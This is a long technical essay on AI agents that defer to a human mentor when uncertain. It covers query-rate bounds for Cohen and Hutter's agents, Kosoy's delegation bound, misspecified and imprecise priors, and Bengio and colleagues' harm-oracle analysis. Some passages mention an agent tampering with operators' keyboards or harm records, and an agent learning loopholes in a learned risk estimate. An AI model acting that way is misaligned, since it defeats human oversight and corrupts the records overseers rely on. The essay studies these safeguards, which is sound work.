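$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} q_t^{\,3}\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

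With two actions, α = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹¹.

The agent can make infinitely many queries even if the sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite. If the query probability $q_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would be about 200 in 10,000 steps and 2,000 in a million. The frequency of queries still has to fall, because if the query probability stayed at 1 percent, each step would add a millionth to the sum, which would eventually exceed any bound.

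The theorem also implies a rate. The average of several probabilities is never more than the cube root of the average of their cubes, so the expected average query probability over the first t steps is at most $(s/t)^{1/3}$, where s is the right-hand side of the theorem. In the example, this bound is above 1, and so useless, until step 5 × 10¹¹. It falls to about 8 percent after 10¹⁵ steps, which would take some 30 million years at one step per second.

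The cubes appear because the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks. If she acted at every step, the proof would limit the sum of the squares of the leftover probability, $q_t$. Learning only when it asks adds another factor of $q_t$ to each term. As the imitator asks less often, it can resolve any remaining disagreement only more slowly.

The factor $\alpha^{-3}$ arises because the agent considers unlikely models. Cohen and colleagues show that the predictions of a weighted average of the top n models converge to the true model's, with an expected total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. If a model with at least a share α of the weight in such an average stayed badly wrong, the average would be wrong too. The model's error can therefore be at most about 1/α times the average's, or 1/α² times after squaring. At most 1/α models can meet the cut-off at once, which adds the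 third factor of 1/α.

A smaller α makes the imitator less likely ever to drop the true model, but reducing α tenfold multiplies the bound by 1,000. If designers keep α at a hundredth of w, reducing both tenfold multiplies it by nearly 10,000. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible. They report that Judah and co-workers showed in 2014 that the number of queries can grow only logarithmically with the required accuracy if the environment restarts after each episode and the demonstrator is close to deterministic.

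They also suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for the first N steps, so that the true model has gained weight by the time the imitator takes over. If this raised w from 0.1 to 0.5, with α kept at a hundredth of w, the bound would fall about 500-fold. The initial N steps would help much less if each wrong model differed from the true one at only one step, because the demonstrator would then rule them out one at a time.

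### The travel agency again

In the travel-agency experiment, the imitator asked far less than the theorem allows. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, 17 possible actions and equal starting weights for all 531,441 models, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum can't have been much above 487, the average number of queries, since the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability. On five eighths of the 32,768 steps, no client needed anything and all the models agreed on doing nothing. On the other 12,300 or so steps, which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked roughly 4 percent of the time.

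A rough calculation accounts for most of the 487. Each client wants each restaurant feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The most persistent wrong models have 1/3 where the truth is 2/3, or the reverse, and each recommendation by the demonstrator supplies 0.23 nats of evidence against them on average. Such a model leaves the plausible set when its weight falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ of the leading model's, which takes 32 nats, or about 140 recommendations. Three clients therefore need about 420, and chance somewhat delays the settling of each client's last feature. Once a client's features are settled, the plausible models agree about her, and the imitator almost never has reason to ask about her again.

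By this estimate, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so an α of 10⁻⁷ would roughly halve it. The theorem's bound grows with the cube of 1/α. The gap is wide partly because this problem is easy, since the three candidate probabilities are far apart and even the less frequent clients return about 2,000 times each. The theorem also has to cover classes in which a wrong model differs from the true one only very rarely, and a realistic class of models of a person could well include such models.

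### The pessimistic agent has only limits

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin, and the query probability tends to zero. Neither result gives a rate. A query probability of 1/ln t would satisfy the limit of zero, yet it is still 11 percent after 10,000 steps and doesn't drop below 1 percent until about step 10⁴³. The imitator's theorem rules out a decline that slow, because the cubes of 1/ln t add up to infinity.

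The proof shows why a rate is hard to get. Suppose a mentor model paired with a world model kept a positive weight and kept predicting at least a fixed amount more reward than the agent's own cautious plan. The agent would keep asking the mentor, and would always have some chance of asking k times in a row. Its world models would then come to predict correctly what follows from k steps of the mentor's policy, so any remaining advantage would have to lie more than k steps ahead. When k is large, discounting makes rewards that far off nearly worthless, which contradicts the assumed advantage.

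The argument works as long as the probability of k queries in a row is positive, however small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a promised advantage of 0.07, k has to reach about 350. If the probability of a query is 8 percent, as in the first boiler example, the probability of 350 queries in a row is about 10⁻³⁸⁴.

Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they know of none for agents in general environments, except for predictions about what follows from an agent's own behaviour. The usual measure of performance is regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the agent earns. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In one, action a earns 1 at every step, and action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. No policy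 does well in both environments, and an agent that doesn't know which one it is in can't find out by experiment without risking the trap.

### A finite bound with an advisor

Kosoy gets a finite bound by adding an advisor, who does the mentor's job, and by allowing only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. Under every hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and the probability that it takes a long-term optimal action is above some small fixed value.

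The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a cut-off. Before acting, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the intended action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.

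An agent with discount factor γ effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of this horizon, and the bound on regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks at the same rate. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the delegation bound is ten times higher and the regret bound is ten times lower. The delegation bound covers the agent's entire infinite run, so when it holds, the agent eventually stops delegating for good. Both bounds also grow roughly as $N^{3/2}$, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses contribute a factor of about 1,000. Both include a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate.

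An agent that always delegated could not match this regret bound, because the advisor only has to choose well occasionally. Where every action is safe, even an advisor who picks at random can meet that requirement. The agent has to stop deferring at some point to perform well.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also proves rates for its agent, which asks about unfamiliar states. Kosoy's guarantee applies only to the discount factor the designer fixes in advance, because the cut-off and the interval length both depend on it. If the operators later want the agent to plan much further ahead, they have to set both again.

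## When do the models never agree, or agree on something false?

The merging theorem assumes that the agent gives the true model some prior weight. If the agent gives it none, its models can still come to agree and the agent can still stop asking, because Bayes' rule favors models that predict better than the others, even if none of them predicts well.

### The closest model wins

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.7. Their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth are 0.020 and 0.087 nats per flip. On average, each flip therefore gives 0.067 nats of evidence for 0.6 over 0.7, and the odds reach 1,000 to 1 after about 100 flips. The plausible set then contains only the model at 0.6, so no disagreement remains even though that model is false.

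*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of models even if none of them is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that it concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the truth, even when the class of models can't be described by finitely many parameters.

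"Closest" means closest on average, and common observations dominate the average. Suppose the boiler's gauge reads high or low with equal probability at each step, and the pressure spikes dangerously about once in a million steps. Model X gives the correct probabilities for the gauge but puts the rate of spikes at one in a billion steps. Model Y has the correct rate of spikes but gives a high reading a probability of 0.51. X's divergence is about 0.000006 nats per step and Y's is about 0.0002, so the odds favour X by 1,000 to 1 after about 36,000 steps. A spike shifts the odds towards Y by a factor of 1,000, but ordinary readings restore X's lead in another 36,000 steps, usually long before the next spike. The agent therefore spends most of its time convinced of X, which underestimates the rate of spikes by a factor of 1,000.

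### Two false models of a fair coin

If two false models are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Berk's 1966 paper includes an example, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple one with coins. The coin is fair, but two equally weighted models give heads a probability of 1/4 and 3/4 respectively. Heads is three times as probable under the second model as under the first, and the reverse holds for tails. Each flip therefore moves the log-odds by ln 3, about 1.1 nats, up or down with equal chance, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift.

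If heads outnumber tails by k, the odds are $3^k$ to 1 in favour of the model that puts the chance of heads at 3/4. After 100 flips the median gap between heads and tails is 6, which gives odds of 729 to 1 for one model over the other. In more than a third of runs the gap is at least 10, and the agent favours one of its two false models by at least 59,000 to 1.

The lead doesn't last, because with probability 1 the walk returns to zero infinitely often. A lead of 10 takes a median of about 220 further flips to disappear. Bengio and colleagues point out that each model's posterior weight keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0 and arbitrarily close to 1.

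Suppose an agent with β at 0.95 asks its mentor whenever both models are in its plausible set. A lead of 3 gives the heavier model 96 percent of the weight, so the agent asks only while the lead is 2 or less. That happens on about 400 of the first 10,000 steps (4 percent) and 4,000 of the first million (0.4 percent). An agent that was learning might show a similar decline. But whenever this agent doesn't ask, its model's probability for the next flip is off by 0.25. It also asks in clusters separated by long gaps, although the coin never changes, so an overseer who sees an agent start asking again can't conclude that the world has changed.

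The agent could detect the problem by testing each model against the data, instead of only against the other model. Suppose heads lead by 100 after 10,000 flips, an ordinary result for a fair coin. The odds in favour of the 3/4 model are then about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. Yet that model predicts 7,500 heads, with a standard deviation of 43, and there were only 5,050. Vovk's Sceptic would have discredited both models long before then. The plausible sets of the pessimistic agent and the imitator depend only on the models' relative weights, so they don't show when every model is failing.

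Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave like them for a long time. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.51, each flip favours the model at 3/4 by 0.022 nats on average, while the random part of each step is about 50 times larger. Chance outweighs the drift for roughly the first 2,500 flips. After that the agent settles on 3/4 and stops asking questions, although its forecast is wrong by 0.24. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives general conditions under which a posterior settles on a single point even though the model may be false.

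### When the meaning of a signal is in doubt

Models can also predict every observation correctly and still disagree about the state of the world that produced them. Suppose an acoustic sensor on the boiler should beep in 70 percent of hours if the seam is cracked and in 30 percent if the seam is sound, but there is a one-in-ten chance that someone wired the sensor backwards.

After enough hours, the agent knows that the sensor beeps 70 percent of the time. Two explanations remain: a cracked seam with a working sensor, or a sound seam with a reversed one. They predict every future beep equally well, so the evidence for a crack never exceeds 9 to 1. An agent that started with a one-third chance of a crack ends at 82 percent, one that started at two thirds ends at 95 percent, and more beeps won't change either figure. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008) sketch a similar case in the working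 version of a paper on how fragile agreement is.

In the published version, *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that each observer becomes almost certain of learning the true state as the doubt about the signals shrinks. But two observers may still fail to agree, however small the doubt.

Suppose the agent expects the sensor to beep in 75 percent of hours if the seam is cracked and 25 percent if it is sound, give or take a quarter of a percentage point. The engineer expects 76 and 24 percent, with the same margin. Each also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the beeps have nothing to do with the seam and could come at any rate. At the start, the agent puts the chance of a crack at one third, and the engineer puts it at two thirds.

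The sensor beeps in 25 percent of hours. To the agent, this is evidence favoring a sound seam by about 200,000 to 1. The engineer expected either 76 or 24 percent, and with enough data she can tell that the rate is neither. She concludes that the sensor is uninformative and goes back to her earlier estimate of a two-thirds chance of a crack. Both now forecast the beeps correctly, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires, but only the agent thinks it is safe to raise the pressure.

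The two don't diverge immediately. Within a few dozen readings, both are nearly sure that the seam is sound, because 25 percent is much closer to 24 than to 76. By a rough calculation, the engineer needs tens of thousands of readings before she stops trusting the sensor. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this: if two observers would agree when certain about the signals, a small enough doubt keeps their beliefs close for any length of time we choose, though they may diverge later.

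More evidence could make the engineer less sure. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal with the example of inspectors looking for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

Only some small doubts have this effect. When the doubt is small random noise around each observer's expected rate, the result depends on the tails of the noise, meaning how quickly large deviations become improbable. Disagreement disappears as the noise shrinks if the tails are thin, as in the normal distribution, but can persist if they are fat, falling only as a power of the deviation. For example, suppose one observer expects the signal to be right 60 percent of the time, the other expects 80 percent, and the tails fall as the inverse square. Each then expects their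 beliefs about the state to end up 20 percentage points apart, even if they start with equal odds. Fat tails can arise from ordinary assumptions, such as a normal distribution whose variance is uncertain.

These results apply to observers who update separately. A single agent that held both views as world models would compare their forecasts, and the engineer's view would lose most of its weight because it got the rate wrong. The fragility therefore matters most between an agent and its mentor, since the agent may become certain and stop asking while the mentor, who has seen the same readings, still thinks the action is dangerous.

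### Priors that the data cannot correct

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that a posterior can go wrong even when the prior seems to leave nothing out. When the prior doesn't exclude the true probabilities, the posterior from independent trials converges on them if each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, like a roll of a die, but it may converge on something else if there are infinitely many.

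David Freedman constructed such a case in 1963, in which each observation is a positive integer. His prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, however small, yet the posterior concentrates on a different distribution. The prior still gives the true distribution itself zero probability, which is easy to miss.

Freedman built that prior to fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use it. So they examined a prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use. It is meant for estimating a fixed quantity from readings whose errors are symmetric but follow a distribution of unknown shape. The prior over shapes centres on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails. For some true shapes with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate swings forever between two wrong values, one on each side of the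 truth, while the average of the readings converges on the true value.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose a gauge always reads 2 units too high or too low, with equal chance, and the agent fits a Cauchy curve of width 1 to its readings. A pair of readings, one above the truth and one below, favours a centre 1.73 units from the truth over the true centre by 25 to 16. After 100 readings, half on each side, the odds against the true centre are about 5 billion to 1. The centres at +1.73 and −1.73 fit equally well on average, so the agent moves between them at random, as it did between the two coins.

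How often this happens depends on how "most" is defined. Doob's theorem rules it out for all truths except a set with prior probability zero, but Freedman showed in 1965 that most pairs of a prior and a truth fail, in a topological sense of "most". Both results can hold because a set of truths can have prior probability zero and still be topologically large.

Designers can avoid the problem. For observations that are whole numbers, Freedman found priors that work whatever the truth is, and there is one arbitrarily close to any prior. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend the "what if" method, which means inventing data, computing the posterior and asking whether it is a reasonable response to the data. They warn against choosing the details of a prior for convenience when a problem has very many unknowns, because those details can outweigh any amount of data.

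Diaconis and Freedman prove that, under some continuity conditions, a prior leads to the truth, whatever the truth is, if and only if any other Bayesian can be sure that its forecasts will merge with their own. This kind of merging is weaker than merging in total variation. These counterexamples don't apply to Cohen and Hutter's agent, because they assume a countable class of models in which the true model has positive weight.

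### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

Even that assumption doesn't help when two models make the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that learns about harm from a record of past harms. In one theory, an entry appears when harm has occurred, and in the other, it appears when the recording process registers harm. The theories otherwise predict the same observations, but the designers want the system to act on the first.

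As long as the recording works, every entry has the same probability under both theories, so the odds between them never change. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the first theory, they are still 9 to 1 after a million correct entries.

The first evidence that distinguishes the theory about actual harm from the theory about recorded harm favours the wrong one. Suppose someone disconnects the boiler's incident log, the boiler room floods, and no entry appears. The probability of a missing entry was, say, 1 percent under the theory about actual harm and 99 percent under the theory about recorded harm. The odds shift from 9 to 1 in favour of the first theory to 11 to 1 against it. More careful record-keeping beforehand would not have helped, because a perfect record provides no evidence for either theory over the other.

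Before any such failure, the agent is like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which had a reason to leave its operators' keyboard alone. Bengio and colleagues show that with a low enough cut-off, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set for as long as the recording works. A cautious agent can therefore refuse to tamper the first time if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful. The agent's safety then depends on a disagreement that the evidence never settles. A designer who raised the cut-off to reduce the number of plausible models might remove the theory that gives the agent a reason not to tamper.

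An unlucky first observation can also permanently lower the odds on the true theory. In another of the paper's examples, two theories differ only about the first observation. If the true theory gave that observation a probability of 1 percent and the false one gave it 100 percent, the odds on the true theory fall a hundredfold and stay at that level, since the theories agree about everything afterward.

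### Can a large enough class contain the truth?

One way to address missing models is to have the agent consider every computer program that outputs probabilities. This class is infinite but countable, so if some program describes the world correctly, that program has positive weight and the merging theorem applies. This doesn't help with models that make identical predictions, but it would fix the example of the two false coins, since the class would include a fair one.

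Bengio and colleagues expect that a theory explaining all the evidence will generally be too large for an agent to evaluate efficiently. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and looking for guarantees that need only partial explanations. But networks make errors, and the researchers say an agent might learn to find loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

A larger class of models also leaves less prior weight for the true one. A common scheme halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, so a true model that takes 1,000 bits starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. Evidence can overcome this quickly. It takes about 693 nats of evidence for the true model's weight to match that of a rival that starts with nearly all the weight. If the true model gives a coin a 0.5 chance of heads and the rival gives it 0.6, that takes about 34,000 flips.

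The cut-off is harder to deal with, because the imitator's α has to be well below the true model's prior weight. By Bengio and colleagues' bound, α must be less than a hundredth of that weight, or below about 10⁻³⁰³, to guarantee with 99 percent probability that the true model never leaves the plausible set. The imitator's bound on the sum of its cubed query probabilities then exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰, though the actual number of queries could be far smaller. By the rough estimate for the travel agency, ruling out a persistent wrong model would take about 3,000 recommendations instead of 140.

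That estimate assumes the wrong models keep making predictions that data can refute. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions, with up to 1,024 candidate theories of the rewards. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action.

A designer who finds that too restrictive can raise α. But if α is 10⁻¹⁴ and the true model starts with a weight of 10⁻³⁰¹, the true model will normally be outside the plausible set until the evidence has raised its weight enormously. Until then, the agent consults only simpler, false models. If those agree, it acts without asking, just as it would if its class didn't contain the true model.

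## What changes if the agent holds a set of priors instead of one?

The agents described so far start with a single prior, which somebody has to choose. Halving a model's weight for every extra bit in its description is one convention among many, and a different convention could put different models into the plausible set. Designers who don't trust any single choice can give the agent a set of priors instead. The agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule and defers when the resulting posteriors differ on something that matters to its choice.

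Philosophers call beliefs represented by a set of priors imprecise credences. The agent's probability for an event becomes an interval, from the lowest probability that any updated prior gives it to the highest. The theorem that a Bayesian's forecasts merge with the truth still applies to each prior that meets its conditions. But this doesn't guarantee that the interval narrows, and evidence sometimes widens it.

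The usual reason to hold a set of priors is that the evidence doesn't single out one. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of an urn with a hundred marbles of unknown colours. An agent that treats "black" and "not black" alike gives black a probability of 1/2. If it instead divides the possibilities equally among the eleven basic colour words of English, black gets 1/11. The philosopher James Joyce, whose view Vallinder examines, concludes that an agent that chose any exact number here would be claiming more than it knows, and that it should keep every prior compatible with its evidence.

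### Walley's interval

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a set of priors for this situation, which statisticians call the imprecise Dirichlet model. Each prior behaves like a stock of s imaginary observations added to the N real ones, and the priors differ in how they divide the imaginary observations among the possible outcomes. If a prior gives a share t of them to some outcome, and the agent has really seen that outcome n times, the prior's probability for seeing it next is

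$$\frac{n + s\,t}{N + s}.$$

As t runs from 0 to 1, this ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). The width of that interval is s/(N + s), whatever the N observations were. With s = 2, the width is 1 before the first observation, 0.25 after six and 0.02 after 98.

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) repeats Walley's example of drawing marbles from a bag and getting blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. The formula doesn't include the number of possible colours, as Walley intended. A single prior with one imaginary marble of each colour would give red a probability of 2/9 if the agent allowed for three colours and 2/17 if it allowed for eleven.

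Suppose the boiler agent may raise the pressure only if the relief valve has less than a 5 percent chance of sticking, and the engineer tests the valve every day. The agent raises the pressure if every prior puts the chance below 5 percent, leaves it alone if none does, and asks the engineer otherwise. If the valve never sticks, the upper end of the interval after N tests is 2/(N + 2), so the agent starts raising the pressure without asking after 39 tests. One failure among those tests would delay this until the 59th. An agent with only the middle prior, which divides the imaginary observations evenly, would need 19 clean tests. So this set of priors behaves much like a single, more cautious prior, and s determines in advance how fast its interval narrows.

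### Evidence that widens the interval

In other cases the agent can be sure, before it looks, that the evidence will widen its interval. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman established the basic results about it in 1993.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, b, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent's set has one prior for each value of b. Each prior treats the two tosses as independent and gives the fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads. The agent can't see the coins, but it learns whether they matched.

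The coins match if both land heads, which has probability 0.5b, or if both land tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − b). A match therefore has probability 0.5 under every prior, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{0.5\,b}{0.5} = b.$$

Learning that the coins match widens the fair coin's probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. If the coins differ, the same calculation gives 1 − b, which covers the same range. An agent that may act only if every prior gives the fair coin at least a 40 percent chance of heads could have acted before the news, but has to ask afterwards, whether the coins match or differ. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

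The widening isn't an error, because once the agent knows that the coins match, a question about the fair coin is also a question about the other coin, about which it knew almost nothing. The interval therefore widens less if the agent has already learned about the second coin. If it had used Walley's priors for that coin and seen 49 heads in 98 earlier tosses, the news would widen the interval only to the range from 0.49 to 0.51. But *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that more data doesn't always help, since in certain models dilation also appears in the limit as the data accumulate.

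No question is certain to bring the agent's probability bounds inside the old ones. Caprio and Seidenfeld, in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, describe this limit of Bayesian updating as well documented. A prior's present probability is the average of its probabilities after each possible answer, so the prior that gives the lowest probability must stay where it is or drop after at least one answer. Even Walley's interval can move past its old bounds as it narrows. After 49 heads in 98 tosses, one more head raises its upper end from 0.51 to about 0.515.

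### Priors too stubborn to move

Walley's interval narrows because s limits how much imaginary evidence any prior contains. Without a limit, the interval may never narrow, which philosophers call belief inertia. In Vallinder's example, an agent tosses a coin of unknown bias and starts with every possible prior, because it has no evidence to rule any out. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its interval for the probability of heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1. A prior equivalent to a million imaginary tosses, 90 percent of them heads, still gives heads a probability of 0.8996, and however many times the agent tosses the coin, the set contains priors with far more imaginary tosses than real ones.

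Joyce mentions, but doesn't endorse, a repair that excludes priors that start near 0 or 1 or that rule out whole ranges of biases. Vallinder proves that this fails, because the agent's interval will always contain the one it started with. Suppose the set contains every imaginary-toss prior that starts between 0.4 and 0.6, however many tosses it is worth. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the weakest priors have moved to about 0.9 and the strongest have hardly moved. The interval now runs from 0.4 to 0.9, so strong evidence of a bias has more than doubled its width.

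For learning to be possible, the designers have to limit the total number of imaginary tosses, as Walley does. Vallinder also suggests that it's enough to keep the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails within fixed bounds, but that limits only a prior's starting estimate. A prior with a million imaginary tosses, 60 percent of them heads, satisfies a limit of two to one, and a thousand real tosses would barely change its estimate.

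Even with Walley's priors, the agent can learn whether the valve will stick only if it sees the outcomes without error. Some of these priors make it nearly certain that the valve never sticks. A single reliable observation of a stuck valve overturns this. But if the test occasionally gives a false reading, an agent using a prior close enough to certainty can attribute every reported failure to false readings, however many there have been. With other priors, it can do the same for every reported success. Its interval for the probability that the valve will actually stick then stays at 0 to 1, no matter how rare false readings are.

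According to Vallinder, inertia is also far more common than the coin example suggests. If an agent has to start with every prior compatible with having no evidence, it will remain maximally uncertain about any statement that its evidence doesn't logically prove or refute. An agent that deferred because of this uncertainty would ask about nearly everything forever. Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case, arguing that someone with no view about how data bear on a question can't learn from the data. Vallinder finds the general version unacceptable, but blames the requirement to include every compatible prior rather than imprecise credences themselves. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise credences.

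### When a whole set merges

Every one of the stubborn priors does learn eventually. Take two that are each worth k imaginary tosses, one with 90 percent heads and the other with 10 percent. After N real tosses, half of them heads, their probabilities for the next toss differ by

$$\frac{0.8\,k}{k+N},$$

which goes to zero as N grows. But after 1,000 tosses the pair with k = 1,000 still differs by 0.4, and the pair with k equal to a million differs by almost 0.8. If the set contains such a pair for every k, some pair always differs by nearly 0.8. The agent asks because of the largest difference in the set, so it can go on asking forever even though every pair merges.

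For the agent to stop deferring, its set of priors has to merge uniformly, which means that the largest total variation distance between any two members goes to zero. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found sufficient conditions for this in 1990, and Stewart and Nielsen restate them in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. They require the set to be closed and convex, meaning it contains its own limits and every weighted average of its members. All members must also give probability zero to the same events, and the set must have finitely many extreme points, which are members that aren't averages of other members, like the corners of a triangle.

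If there are three corners, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to each of the three pairs, so the two corners in each pair eventually come within any chosen distance of each other and stay there. Every other member remains a weighted average of the corners after updating, though the weights change, so no two members are ever further apart than the two most distant corners. The whole set is therefore within the chosen distance once the last pair of corners is. With infinitely many corners there may be no last pair, in which case this argument doesn't work.

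Stewart and Nielsen add that any subset of such a set also merges uniformly, whether or not it is convex. So a designer can ensure uniform merging by giving the agent a finite list of priors that agree about which events are impossible. They also extend the theorem, under some further conditions, to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

The conditions aren't strictly necessary, since the interval for Walley's priors narrows even though the set has no finite list of corners. But Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that the conditions are hard to relax. For example, it isn't enough that, for any chosen distance, every prior in the set lies within that distance of one of a finite selection. Priors that start close together can move far apart after an unlikely observation. Two priors whose probabilities never differ by more than one in a million may disagree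 completely after an event that both gave a one-in-a-million chance.

A set of priors that merges in the long run can still dilate along the way. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen recall that Seidenfeld and his co-workers observed that the short run is often of greater interest than the limit. This is true for an agent that has to decide today whether to ask.

### Discarding priors that predicted badly

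A designer who wants a large set can let the agent drop priors that have predicted poorly. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) proposed such a rule in a study of how investors learn. The agent keeps a prior only if the probability it gave to the whole record is at least α times the highest that any prior in the set gave. The imitator's α works similarly but applies to posterior weights, which the priors here don't have. The agent repeats the test on the whole record after every observation, so a discarded prior can return.

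Suppose the set contains one prior for each possible bias of a coin, and each is certain of its own value. Updating can't move any of them, so only discarding can narrow the interval. If half the tosses land heads, the result depends on α like this:

| α | Interval after 1,000 tosses | Tosses until the width is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.466 to 0.534 | about 11,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.441 to 0.559 | about 34,500 |
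| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.375 to 0.625 | about 161,000 |
| 0 (keep every prior) | 0 to 1 | never |

The coin and the tosses are the same in every row, so only the threshold α determines when, or whether, the agent stops asking. As in the travel agency example, a very cautious threshold is practical here, because the number of tosses before the agent stops asking grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁴ multiplies that number by 14, but at α = 0 the agent asks forever.

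Walley's interval reached a width of 0.02 after only 98 tosses because each of his priors averages over all the possible biases. After 49 heads in 98 tosses, his priors nearly agree about the next toss. But a coin with a bias of 0.4 is about 14 percent as likely as a fair coin to produce that record, so it still passes the test at α = 0.1. An agent that compares Walley's priors may therefore stop asking while coins with noticeably different biases still fit the evidence.

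A stricter threshold (a larger α) is more likely to exclude the prior with the true bias. After many tosses, the probability that this prior fails the test at any given moment is about 3 percent if α is 0.1, and about 0.02 percent if α is 0.001. It returns to the set once the record of tosses looks more typical.

Vallinder considers a simpler rule, which discards any prior that gave the latest evidence less than some fixed probability. Under this rule, the agent can end up with no priors, and the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives and on how much of it the agent learns at once. If the threshold is one in 1,000, a prior that assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair survives any number of tosses that the agent sees one at a time. But the agent discards it after learning ten results together, since every exact sequence of ten has a probability of 1/1,024. Epstein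 and Schneider's rule avoids these problems because it compares the priors on the full record and always keeps the best one.

But discarding doesn't end deference if the agent treats part of the world as impossible to learn. Epstein and Schneider imagine an urn of five balls. A coin toss fixes the colour of one ball, and the other four include at least one black and one white. If the urn never changes, repeated draws with replacement reveal its composition, and the interval for drawing black shrinks to a point. In another version, a new administrator replaces the four balls before every draw, under the same restriction. The agent can still learn the colour of the fixed ball. But if that ball is black, the next urn may hold anywhere from two to four black balls, so the interval for drawing black stays at 0.4 to 0.8 however many draws the agent sees.

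Even the agent's doubt about the fixed ball can grow at first. In Epstein and Schneider's example, three of every five draws are black. More combinations of past urns could explain a longer record, so with α at 0.001, the interval for the fixed ball's colour is wider after 20 draws than after five, and it narrows only later.

Epstein and Schneider's model assumes a division between what can and can't be learned, so the designer has to supply it. A boiler agent that treats the quality of each fuel delivery as unlearnable will keep asking, even if the supplier has sent identical fuel for ten years. If the agent instead treats the quality as fixed, it will stop asking and may keep acting alone after the supplier changes.

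### Is a persistent gap a good reason to ask?

With the changing urns, the agent has a sound reason to keep asking, because past draws can't show what the next administrator will do. A single prior would replace the whole interval with one number. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, discusses Gordon Belot's objection that a Bayesian with one prior is certain in advance of solving problems that no method seems likely to solve. Weatherson replies that the objection doesn't extend neatly to Bayesians with imprecise credences, and he counts this in their favour. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, also argues for sometimes leaving it indeterminate which of two outcomes is more likely. Someone deciding alone must still act after suspending judgement, but an agent with a mentor can pass the choice to her.

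A wide interval, however, shows only that the agent's priors differ, and the mentor may know no more than the agent does. If the engineer has no information about the next urn either, the agent gains nothing by asking her. Belief inertia makes the problem worse because the interval is as wide after a thousand tosses as before the first, so the engineer can't tell from a question how much the agent has learned. She would also spend time on questions about a coin that is plainly close to fair, and might well stop considering them carefully. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it received some evidence before or after it became aware of a new possibility. Two agents with the same information could then differ about whether to ask.

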